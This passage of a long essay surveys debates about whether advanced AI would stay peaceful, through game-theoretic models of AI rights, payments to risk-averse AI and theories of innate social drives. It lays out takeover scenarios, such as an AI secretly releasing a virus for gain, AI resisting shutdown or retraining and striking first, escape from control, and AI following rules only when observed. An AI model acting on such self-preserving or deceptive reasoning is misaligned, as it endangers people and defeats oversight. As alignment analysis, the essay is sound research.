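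He gives cheating with ChatGPT as a recent example of this process. Many students cheat because it works, and he expects schools to change their rules, perhaps by supervising all written work, until cheating no longer works. But the same trial and error produced laws that treated people as property.

The assumption of human-level ability matters because the paperclip maximiser obeys the law only if it would probably get caught breaking it. Byrnes replies with the example of a pandemic, which would not make AI systems ill. Suppose an AI system has a business contract with people who are managing their part badly, and its wealth would double if they died. It could secretly release a virus, with a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so a system that cared only about its average wealth would release the virus.

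Barnett answers that, in the near future, a pandemic would damage the economy on which AI systems depend, and the survivors would retaliate. In the long run people would be less able to retaliate, but he thinks AI systems would also have less reason to harm them. He compares people in that future to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone else's way. The comparison is not very reassuring, because farmers and settlers who wanted hunter-gatherers' land took most of it, even from groups that were in nobody's way. Barnett also considers the similar case of wild animals, whose habitats people destroy without meaning them harm. He thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also protect weaker agents in general, since any AI system could itself become obsolete one day.

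He also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that wars between rational parties are failures of bargaining. As in the earlier example of paperclips and staples, some agreement would leave both sides better off than fighting. Byrnes points out that this agreement may be extortion. An AI system sure to win could demand nearly everything people own in return for not attacking, and people would still be better off accepting. Barnett concedes this could happen, but he thinks AI systems would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, and would probably get a comfortable retirement.

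### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, turn the case for AI rights into a formal model. They consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can predict how people will act, and have "moderate power", meaning that they have some chance of escaping human control or defeating humanity but would run a serious risk in trying. People can control weaker systems without offering them anything, and much stronger ones might not want anything people could offer.

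Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company has a reason to switch off or retrain a system that spends any effort on goals of its own. The system has a reason to resist, because being switched off or retrained would stop it from achieving those goals. It also has a reason to act against people in general, since the police and the government would side with the company.

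The model treats all AI systems as one player and all humans as another. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. A limited attack would only invite a counterattack. In this table and those that follow, the AI system's payoff comes first unless stated otherwise:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
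| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Any attack destroys some resources, so the total falls from 6,000 to 5,000 if one side attacks. If both sides attack, they destroy more, and the total falls to 2,000. The attacker has an advantage, so a side that expects an attack does better to attack too.

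The result is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, although both sides would get three times as much if they left each other alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including those of a stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

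Laws that only threatened to punish a violent AI system would make no difference in this game. The system already expects people to switch it off, so punishment would not leave it any worse off.

### Why a right not to be switched off is not enough

Lawmakers could instead forbid companies to delete AI systems or change their goals without good reason. Companies could still make the systems work for them all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting them. The legal protection improves the AI system's position when it obeys:

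| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans exploit the AI system, it now gets more by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000). If it obeys, humans get more by exploiting it (3,500) than by ignoring it (3,000). Exploitation and obedience therefore form an equilibrium, which is peaceful but unfair. If humans became kinder and stopped exploiting the system, they would be less safe, because it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

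This peace disappears if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but now humans have only 3,999 to divide when the AI system obeys. No division works, because humans must give the AI system more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring it, which adds up to more than 4,000.

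The AI system also has to believe that people will go on respecting its rights. Every concession requires people to give something up, so the system may expect them to take the concession back when they can. This problem gets worse if people expect the system to be stronger than they are in ten years, because they then have a reason to attack while they can still win. Knowing this, the system has a reason to attack first.

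### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. Corporations already have these rights. To see how contracts help, consider a single sale. The buyer's payoff comes first:

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **No payment, no delivery** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
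| **Delivery, but no payment** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Payment, but no delivery** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Payment and delivery** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without enforcement, the sale is another prisoner's dilemma, so neither side would bother to make the deal. With enforcement, a party who doesn't get what the other promised can sue, and a court makes the other pay compensation. Both lose something through the lawsuit, so they get 2 each. The buyer now gets 3 instead of 2 by paying a seller who delivers, and 2 instead of 1 by paying one who doesn't, so the buyer always does better by paying, and the seller likewise by delivering.

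A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other wouldn't work, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, and the two sides could make a series of them. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes, then make another deal. Each side would get what it wants gradually instead of seizing it all at once.

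The other two rights protect these bargains. If AI systems couldn't own property, their makers could confiscate whatever the systems earned. If AI systems couldn't sue for injury, people could threaten to destroy them unless they accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities without oversight or keep their activities private. These freedoms could make the systems suddenly more powerful, or make it harder for people to judge their power.

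In the combined game, each side chooses between attacking and trading. Each trade gives both sides 3, and an attack ends the game:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

The figure in the last cell is each side's total gain from 1,667 trades, at 3 per trade (3 × 1,667 = 5,001). That is more than either side could get from a surprise attack, so if both expect at least that many trades, neither gains by attacking a partner who wants to trade.

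Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because the best reply to an attack is to attack. The rights have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. Suppose the AI system thinks humans will trade with probability p, and peaceful trade is worth a total of V to it. Trading gives it pV on average and attacking gives it 5000p + 1000(1 − p), so trading is better if p > 1000/(V − 4000). If V is 5,001, the system must be more than 99.9% sure that humans will trade. If V is 10,000, any probability above one in six is enough.

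Salib and Goldstein expect V to be far above 5,000, because trade can continue indefinitely. They also argue that granting the rights would itself build confidence, because it would show AI systems that people intend to trade and understand what they would lose by fighting.

### How much trade would be enough

The calculation above ignores the discount factor. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if a player is too impatient, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of gains of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With δ = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so a surprise attack is better.

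How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 per trade means valuing gains a year away about 20% less than gains today. If they trade once a month, the difference is less than 1%, which requires great patience. δ would also fall if trade became less likely to continue, for example because machines had learned to do everything people do.

The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned earlier. If the attacker kept those earnings, it could trade peacefully for years and then attack once future trade was worth less than 5,000. Earlier trade would not prevent this and might increase what there was to seize. Peace therefore depends on the value of future trade, and so on people still having something to offer.

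AI systems could also spend their earnings on becoming powerful enough not to need peace. Salib and Goldstein would counter this by imposing duties along with the rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence and require them to report how they use computing power. Fines could deter them from breaking these rules, because they would have money to lose. But Salib and Goldstein accept that no legal incentive would restrain a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human labour.

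As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other, which have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These studies concern people, who may come to like those they trade with, so we can't tell from them whether trade would have the same effect on a mind that never became fond of anyone.

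Another difficulty is that a single AI system might gain by robbing people even if AI systems as a whole lost by it. A model that treats all AI systems as one player cannot represent this. In one of Salib and Goldstein's own historical examples, inquisitors in Portugal singled out rich Jewish merchants because they could extort or seize the merchants' wealth. The country lost valuable trade, and foreigners became reluctant to do business there, but the inquisitors kept what they took while others bore most of the loss.

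### When each side already depends on the other

The first table describes two sides with no dealings before the game begins. In reality, advanced AI systems would probably emerge in an economy that already relied on them. Suppose an AI system manages supply chains and electricity grids, while people own and maintain the power stations and data centres. Fighting would then damage things both sides use, and the payoffs might be:

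| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 500, 500 | 4000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 3000 | 3500, 3500 |

Humans now prefer peace if they expect the AI system to be peaceful, because they get 3,500 by ignoring it but only 3,000 by attacking it. But the AI system still does better by attacking, whatever humans do. Humans can work this out, so they attack too, and both get 500. Moderate dependence makes the war more destructive without preventing it.

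Now suppose the AI system also depends on people to build and repair its data centres and to mine the raw materials, and that people depend more on the system too:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 500, 500 | 3000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 2000 | 4000, 4000 |

Here the AI system loses 1,000 by attacking peaceful humans, so peace is an equilibrium even without repeated trade. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, but the AI system prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two in three, and humans prefer peace as long as they think the chance of an AI attack is below four in five.

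The decisive difference between the two tables is whether the AI system would be worse off without people. It could come to depend on them less by building robots to maintain its data centres, perhaps just to save money. The payoffs could then move from the second table back towards the first, even if neither side intended a war.

### Paying AI systems that dislike risk

The discussion so far has assumed that AI systems care only about what they would get on average. In 2026 the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley proposed making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that they would rather accept a small, certain payment than gamble on seizing everything. Many people are similarly risk-averse about money. Someone who values a second million dollars much less than the first will not bet the first on an even chance of doubling it.

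Suppose an AI system values having x million dollars at 1 − 2⁻ˣ. The first million is worth 0.5 to it, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and owning the whole world is worth no more than 1. If it tries to seize everything, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing, so the attempt is worth at most 0.9. A guaranteed payment of $5 million is worth 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97, so the system takes the payment. If it valued every dollar equally, it would gamble, because a 90% chance of owning the world is worth far more than $5 million.

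Payments can stay small even when the odds of a takeover are good. This system would accept about $3.3 million to give up a 90% chance of success, $6.6 million to give up a 99% chance and $10 million to give up a 99.9% chance. Risk aversion could also prevent the pandemic in Byrnes's example, since such a system would not risk losing all its money for a 60% chance of doubling it.

The proposal doesn't require an AI system to care about people, but developers must instil a particular attitude to risk in it and check that they have succeeded. The system must also trust people to pay. If it thought there was only an 80% chance that they would, it would value the $5 million offer at about 0.78 and prefer the gamble.

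Byrnes objects that such offers would stop working once a system can act freely in the world. A system that could earn or steal a few million dollars would not need people to pay it. Its dislike of risk could even make it dangerous. A system with all the money it wanted might still see a 5% chance that people would switch it off. If it could disempower them with only a 1% chance of failure, attacking would be the safer choice.

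The proposal is easier to defend for an earlier stage, when people still control the computers a system runs on. At that stage, the system would have to escape before it could earn anything for itself, so a payment would only need to be more attractive than a risky escape attempt. People could also pay it to reveal that it had goals its developers hadn't intended, or to report other systems that were planning to escape. This might give developers time to make safer systems before payments stopped working.

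## The view that equilibria cannot make an AI system care

Payments, laws and contracts work only while people can offer an AI system more than it could take. Byrnes thinks cooperative habits have the same weakness. If an AI system had cooperated for decades because cooperating served its interests, he would expect it to stop soon after that was no longer true. Only a system that valued people for their own sake would keep cooperating, and he doesn't think any equilibrium could make a system value people that way.

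### Habits and values

In his reply to Millidge's keynote, Byrnes draws two distinctions, one between intrinsic concern and instrumental cooperation, the other between acting on an earlier conclusion and reasoning from scratch each time. Together they give three possible reasons for helping a friend:

| Why the agent helps a friend | What the agent does once helping stops paying |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic concern | Goes on helping |
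| Habitual cooperation | Stops when it notices the change |
| Instrumental cooperation, recalculated each time | Stops at once |

Byrnes thinks people drop habits like those in the middle row all the time. As a child he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and gave this up almost as soon as it stopped serving him well. He has walked the same way for decades without thinking about it, but he would immediately learn another way to walk in high heels. He says this takes no special intelligence, because even the dumbest person you know has thousands of these habits and can change any of them or add exceptions.

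If he is right, rules of thumb are less secure than Millidge's argument about limited computation suggests. For example, a thief who finds it too much effort to check every opportunity would still notice if the town's only police officer moved away.

Byrnes counts only the motive in the top row as real friendship. Agents that calculate would betray their allies as soon as cooperation stopped being useful, and agents that follow habits might take a bit longer to realise that they could. He doesn't value either kind of cooperation in itself, so a civilisation of machines that cooperated for these reasons would lack something he wants the distant future to contain. He makes a similar point about curiosity, play and anger. A strategic enough AI system could explore or retaliate whenever that was useful, without any urge to do so.

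Byrnes also describes his first distinction as one between what evolution worked out and what an individual works out in a lifetime, but the two distinctions don't quite match. In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), his examples of desires include world peace, which nobody is born wanting but which people can want as an end in itself. In his theory, such a desire lasts only if some innate reward supports it. This condition makes the theory harder to test. Some people who grew up poor still can't throw food away after they become rich, which looks like a habit that has outlived its usefulness. Byrnes could reply that an innate reward, perhaps one that makes them proud of thrift, keeps the habit going. To check this, we would need to know independently what the innate rewards are.

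### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes explains these rewards in terms of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a part that genes specify in detail, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part produces the rewards, such as pleasure from eating when hungry.

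He proposes that one circuit there responds to other people's feelings. Its effect depends on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | *Sympathy Reward*: you feel good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | *Approval Reward*: you feel good when they think well of you and bad when they think badly of you |
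| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you enjoy their suffering | *Provocation Reward*: you enjoy picking fights with them |

Sympathy Reward is stronger for people who seem important to you, and it doesn't require you to see them. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why sight isn't needed. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one that you have good reason to believe is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could stop the feeling by closing your eyes. He thinks the brain therefore learns which thoughts resemble the sight of a spider, and punishes those thoughts too. In the same way, the thought of a distant friend in pain is unpleasant. This would also explain why Byrnes refuses to vaporise aliens he will never meet.

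But if suffering is unpleasant to think about, people can feel better by not thinking about it. According to *Social drives 1*, they do this by looking away, by seeing the sufferer as an enemy, an automaton or someone unimportant, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. Slave owners could do most of these things, so people may have had innate sympathy even though, as Millidge observes, slavery troubled almost nobody for most of history. Still, this history shows that sympathy may achieve little without help. Byrnes thinks part of the help comes from Approval Reward, because people like to imagine that others admire their compassion.

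*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives Approval Reward a much larger role in everyday life. This reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Like sympathy, it responds to thoughts. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when putting on a pair at home, because part of their mind imagines the friends' reaction. Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person did something like this 10,000 times a day. He thinks this is how a norm becomes part of someone's self-image, and why people are somewhat reluctant to break it even when nobody will find out.

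Approval Reward could reinforce honesty, ruthlessness or a fashion for baggy jeans equally well. This fits Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any rule. An AI system with Approval Reward would therefore not necessarily be kind, since much would depend on whose approval it wanted.

A commenter objects that the theory doesn't explain how people began to enforce norms. You can win approval by punishing a liar if everybody knows that honest people do this, but the first person to punish a liar wouldn't have shown anyone that they valued honesty. Byrnes replies that the pattern could start with ordinary conflicts. For example, Alice wants pizza and gets angry with her sister Beth, who is persuading their parents to buy sushi. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what that person does. They can then show their friends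 what they value by getting angry at the right people. Starting costly punishment when nearly everyone shirks is a similar problem, but here the first punishers act out of anger and don't need to expect any benefit.

The evidence for this account is indirect. Byrnes says science has not yet identified the groups of neurons that he thinks separate friends from enemies, and he calls this part of his account speculative. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* independently argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. But approval could do that without the circuit Byrnes proposes. Another commenter complains that Byrnes stretches the concept too far, even using it to explain why people save up for a car, and that it is unclear what it predicts that other theories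 don't.

Sociopaths may be the most useful evidence. Byrnes thinks they feel both rewards very weakly or not at all, because other people cause them little physiological arousal. They grow up among the same laws, reputations and repeated dealings as everyone else, and many learn to cooperate when it suits them. If they still don't care about others, living in a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough to make someone care, at least when their brain lacks the usual rewards. However, Byrnes infers the missing rewards largely from sociopaths' behaviour, so he can't also use that behaviour as independent proof of his theory.

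### Why indifference is the default

Byrnes thinks a learning system would be indifferent to human welfare unless something in its reward function made it care. People are likewise indifferent to most things they could care about, and this indifference needs no explanation. Byrnes, for example, doesn't care whether the number of leaves on a tree is odd or even.

For example, suppose a system keeps an estimate, V, of how rewarding it is to help people, and after each encounter adds 0.1(r − V) to it, where r is the reward it received. While people repay its help, r = 1 and V settles at 1. Then people run out of things to offer, and r falls to 0. After n more encounters, V = 0.9ⁿ. If helping takes effort equivalent to a reward of 0.2, the system stops helping after 16 encounters, when V has fallen to about 0.19.

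Now suppose a second system also gets an innate reward of 0.5 whenever it sees that it has made someone better off. When people can no longer return its help, V falls towards 0.5 instead of 0, and the system goes on helping. The years in which people returned the help have no lasting effect on either system. Without the innate reward, a system that could plan ahead might stop helping in fewer than 16 encounters, just as Byrnes changed his calendar without first missing a series of appointments.

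Developers could reward an AI system for being kind, but they can only reward what they observe. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire for people to notice it following the rules, which it could satisfy while breaking them in private. Approval Reward in humans differs because it responds to a person's own thoughts, including thoughts about what others would say if they knew. Byrnes expects future systems based on reinforcement learning to have nothing like it unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. *Foom & Doom 2*, also by Byrnes, predicts that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will not be even "slightly nice".

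Byrnes argues that evolution gave people these rewards because people are not very good planners, though a good planner could get the same benefits without them. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know they will regret it. Similarly, our ancestors probably kept more allies if they enjoyed being liked than if they had to keep remembering why allies were useful. Formal models of how concern evolves make this idea more precise, but Byrnes doesn't expect advanced AI systems to have the weakness in planning that made these rewards useful to humans.

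He also thinks human institutions depend on Approval Reward, which would be a problem for those who expect law to protect people. He guesses that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, so honest police officers and judges can usually deal with the corrupt few. If every officer were always looking for a safe chance to steal, someone would have to watch them, and someone else would have to watch the watchers. As evidence, he notes that giving a corrupt country a good constitution doesn't make its institutions work like Switzerland's.

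Barnett thinks societies adjust their rules until cheating no longer benefits the cheater, and gives innate motives much less weight. The failure of imported constitutions doesn't settle how much innate motives matter, because it could equally mean that a corrupt country is stuck in a bad equilibrium. When nearly every official takes bribes, one who refuses may gain nothing and lose their job, whatever their innate drives.

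### Nate Soares's four propositions

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of the brain. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) responds to the hope that an AI system trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to value kindness for its own sake. Supporters of this hope point out that sociopaths have not taken over humanity. They argue that caring seems useful because people are good at detecting those who don't really care about them. Soares replies with four propositions.

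The first is that *other mechanisms could have served the same purpose as kindness*. Kind people had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because they found it easier to form alliances. But an agent could also win allies by building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its mind, or merging with them. Millidge expects AI systems to have these abilities, so his reasons for thinking that they will cooperate well are also reasons to doubt that they will need kindness to do so.

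Soares's second proposition is that *human kindness depends on many accidents of our ancestry*. Even a mind that solved the problem of trust by adopting some of its partners' goals would have to settle how many of those goals to adopt, how long to be patient, which kinds of cheating to notice and how to guard against fakers. Evolution settled these questions for creatures with slow neurons, limited food and a particular social life. A very different mind might settle each one differently, and we might not recognise the result as kindness. For example, power tends to corrupt people, and an AI system might have a similar weakness with a different trigger, which nobody would know to guard against.

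Third, *empathy may depend on how human brains work*. Soares finds it plausible that people understand one another with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining another person's pain causes something like pain. An AI system might represent humans separately from itself and have nothing that corresponds closely to pain, so the same training could leave it without empathy. He suggests that people who have known only human minds might expect empathy from any mind, just as people who have known only animals might expect every powerful vehicle to taste good when cooked because horses do.

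Byrnes thinks that even shared machinery would not be enough, because something in the reward function also has to sustain the reaction to another person's pain. If your pain troubled me only because it resembled mine, my brain would eventually learn to tell the two apart. Similarly, if only visible spiders triggered a punishment, my brain would learn that a spider behind the sofa was harmless.

The fourth proposition is that *kindness might not survive reflection*. An AI system could be kind to particular people but recommend ruthless strategies when thinking about game theory in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the game theory was right and remove its kindness. Or it might find that it was kind only to people it could see, and resolve the inconsistency by caring about nobody instead of everybody. Soares notes that reflection can also improve people. Someone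 who enjoys sneering at opponents may eventually stop because of a slight doubt about it, even though the pleasure was much stronger. He concludes that small differences in how a mind reflects can greatly change what it ends up valuing.

Soares admits that each of his detailed scenarios is implausible by itself. He argues that there are many ways to go wrong, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. If kindness had a 50% chance of surviving each of four independent obstacles, it would survive all four about 6% of the time, but with a 90% chance at each, it would survive about 66% of the time. The obstacles also may not be independent, since developers who understood one of them would probably be better at handling the others.

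### Whether training could still reach kindness

One commenter reviewed many of the posts on shard theory, which holds that reinforcement builds up many separate values, each active in certain situations. The commenter accepts that kindness will not appear by default, but thinks it may have an attractor basin, so that training would only need to get a system close enough to kindness.

On this view, developers don't need to repeat human evolution, which the commenter considers hopeless anyway. The accidents of our ancestry affect us today only through the brains they produced. If engineers learned how those brains generate concern, they could try to build something similar without reproducing conditions such as slow neurons or scarce food. If empathy requires a mind to model others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, that becomes a design requirement. The commenter even expects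 developers to meet it by accident, because reusing machinery is an easy shortcut and machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts.

The commenter replies that a system that already valued altruism, and was glad that it did, would avoid resolving its inner conflicts during reflection in ways that destroyed its altruism. People who love their children don't usually reason their way out of loving them. But this applies only once the value is secure, and the commenter agrees that making it secure would probably be difficult.

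These replies support Byrnes more than Millidge. They suggest that designers who understood concern well enough could create it deliberately, as Byrnes hopes. They give no reason to think that AI systems competing with one another would develop it on their own.

### Learning morality from text

Today's language models are a more serious challenge to Byrnes, because they seem to have acquired moral ideas without any innate social drive. They first learn through *pretraining*, predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Millidge argues that people also learn most of what they know by absorbing information in this way, since rewards are rare and convey far less. In his 2025 exchange with Byrnes, he pointed out that Claude Opus can reason in detail about unfamiliar situations using moral intuitions it got from human writing and from later training on a written set of principles. He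 saw no clear reason why such intuitions could not serve the same function as human social instincts.

Byrnes accepts that these models are mostly fine, but he thinks they absorb culture differently from people. A language model is trained to predict what a person would write, and then writes what it predicts. In a human mind, prediction and motivation are separate, so a historian can know exactly what an inquisitor would say about heretics without wanting to burn one. Byrnes worries that future AI systems will, like the historian, be able to predict what people would say without sharing their motives.

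He gives three reasons to expect this. First, and most importantly, he thinks a different kind of AI, which does not imitate people, will replace language models. He cites AlphaZero, which learned to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself, and which pursues only victory. He believes imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, so a system that founded and ran innovative companies better than any person would have to learn in a way closer to AlphaZero's. Second, even if language models remain, he expects reinforcement learning to shape them more and more. Third, he expects competition to favour aggressive systems that are willing to bend rules, because AI systems will have to get things done while adversaries try to manipulate them.

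We can make the second reason more precise. When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, they often add a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of an action by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward the action earns and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model lies in 1% of the situations where it could, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 99. If lying earns nothing extra, the rate stays at 1%. The rate rises to about 7% if Δ/β is 2, 60% if it is 5, and 97% if it is 8. Reinforcement learning need not erode what a model learned from text, but it can do so quickly when developers unintentionally reward bad behaviour.

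A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a later post by Byrnes about artificial superintelligence, objects that developers already use increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. An optimist could argue that even a system that pursued goals relentlessly would have human-like goals if it had started by imitating humans. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this. It notes that pretraining usually accounts for most of a model's computation and data, and suggests that later training may not easily overwrite tendencies acquired early. But those tendencies need not be good, because pretraining text includes fiction about dangerous machines and research papers about AI systems that scheme.

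Byrnes agrees that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they have imitated people who do. Some pessimists say this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he can't tell whether they are right, because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI. His view is therefore much stronger as a warning about systems that learn without imitating people than as a prediction about the successors of today's models.

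Even Millidge doesn't think reading about morality would be enough. He wants developers to find out how to turn moral ideas a model can state into values it feels, and he thinks understanding human compassion would help. Byrnes is working on a related problem for AI systems that learn as the brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers giving them versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward without the rewards for hurting enemies, but he has no finished design. Such systems would not grow up in a human body, in a human family or at human speed, so the same rewards might not make them care about the same things. He is unsure whether a wish for approval would restrain a system that nobody could shame.

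## Whether selection produces real concern or calculated cooperation

Byrnes hopes that designers can give AI systems something like human social drives. Evolution gave people those drives without a designer, even though it favoured only traits that helped their ancestors leave descendants. So selection can produce creatures that care about others for their own sake, at least under some conditions.

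Economists look for these conditions in models where preferences evolve. People in these models do whatever best satisfies their own preferences, which may include kindness, guilt or spite. But how many descendants or imitators they have depends only on their material payoffs, such as food or money, so concern for others can spread only if people who have it end up with higher material payoffs than people who don't.

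### When others can see your preferences

Caring about something besides your own payoff can raise that payoff, because others treat you according to what they expect you to do. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player might get 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If some players feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 2 when they defect on a cooperator, doing so is worth only 1 to them, so they would rather cooperate and get 2. They still defect on defectors, because they feel no guilt about it and 1 is better than 0.

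If everyone can see who feels guilt, two guilt-prone players can safely cooperate and get 2 each. All other pairs defect and get 1 each. If players are paired at random and a share x are guilt-prone, the guilt-prone players average 1 + x and the selfish players average 1, so guilt can spread even when it is rare. If nobody can see who feels guilt, a guilt-prone player who cooperates with a selfish one gets 0 while the selfish one gets 3, and guilt dies out.

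Guilt can persist in a population even if partners only sometimes recognise selfish players. Suppose that nearly everyone is guilt-prone and that partners recognise a selfish player with probability q. The selfish player gets 1 when recognised and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2q on average, while everyone else gets about 2. Selfishness therefore fails to spread if q is above 1/2.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general result about players who meet at random in symmetric games. If players can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

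If others can read an agent's motives, selection may favour kindness, but it may also favour a credible readiness to fight. In the hawk–dove game, an animal that clearly prefers injury to backing down gets all the food from any rival that calculates, because the rival does better by leaving with nothing than by fighting.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make human preferences partly visible. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner, but benefits from this only if others can tell. Blushes, facial expressions and tone of voice help them tell, because they are hard to control. Anger can protect people in the same way, since few would cheat someone who is sure to take revenge regardless of the consequences. Frank thinks such emotions commit people to acts that will be against their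 interest when the time comes.

Frank tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Students talked in small groups for half an hour, then played a single private round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted each person's choice. Only about a quarter of choices were defections, but more than half of the predictions of defection were correct. The students could predict the behavior of near-strangers better than chance, although they made many mistakes.

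Frank also explains why cheats don't disappear. The more honest people there are, the less reason anyone has to check for cheats. Suppose that honest people can always recognise a cheat, but that checking takes effort worth 0.2. Let h be the share of honest people. Those who check get 2 from an honest partner and 1 from a cheat, or 0.8 + h on average after subtracting the effort. Those who trust everybody average 2h, so checking is worthwhile only while h is below 0.8. Above that, honest people stop checking and the share of cheats rises. Below it, they check and the share of cheats falls, provided that honest people start as more than a fifth of the population. The population therefore settles with about one cheat in five, and honest people would survive because others can recognise them.

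### Why assortment favours a kind of morality

Preferences other than selfishness can evolve even if nobody can see them. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that this can happen when people meet others with the same preferences more often than chance would have it. Assortment helped cooperative behaviour to spread in the simple population models described earlier, and here it determines what people want. The theorem concerns people whose utility is

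u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

Here x is your strategy, y is your partner's strategy, and π(x, y) is your material payoff. The last term, π(x, x), is the payoff you would get if your partner also used x. The number κ, from 0 to 1, is the *degree of morality*. At κ = 0 you are purely selfish, and at κ = 1 you always do what would be best if everyone did it. The latter resembles Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow.

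According to the theorem, the evolutionarily stable κ equals the *index of assortment*, σ. For a rare type in a large population, σ is the probability of meeting someone of the same type. It is 1/2 for full siblings who each take after one parent at random, because a child with a rare preference almost always got it from just one parent, and a sibling has an even chance of taking after that parent too.

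To see why the theorem holds, suppose nearly everyone plays y and a few newcomers play x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets someone who plays y, so newcomers average (1 − σ)·π(x, y) + σ·π(x, x), which is the utility function above with κ = σ. If the established population has that degree of morality, its members already play whatever maximises this expression, so newcomers who behave differently can't do better.

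In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 2κ |
| **You defect** | 3 − 2κ | 1 |

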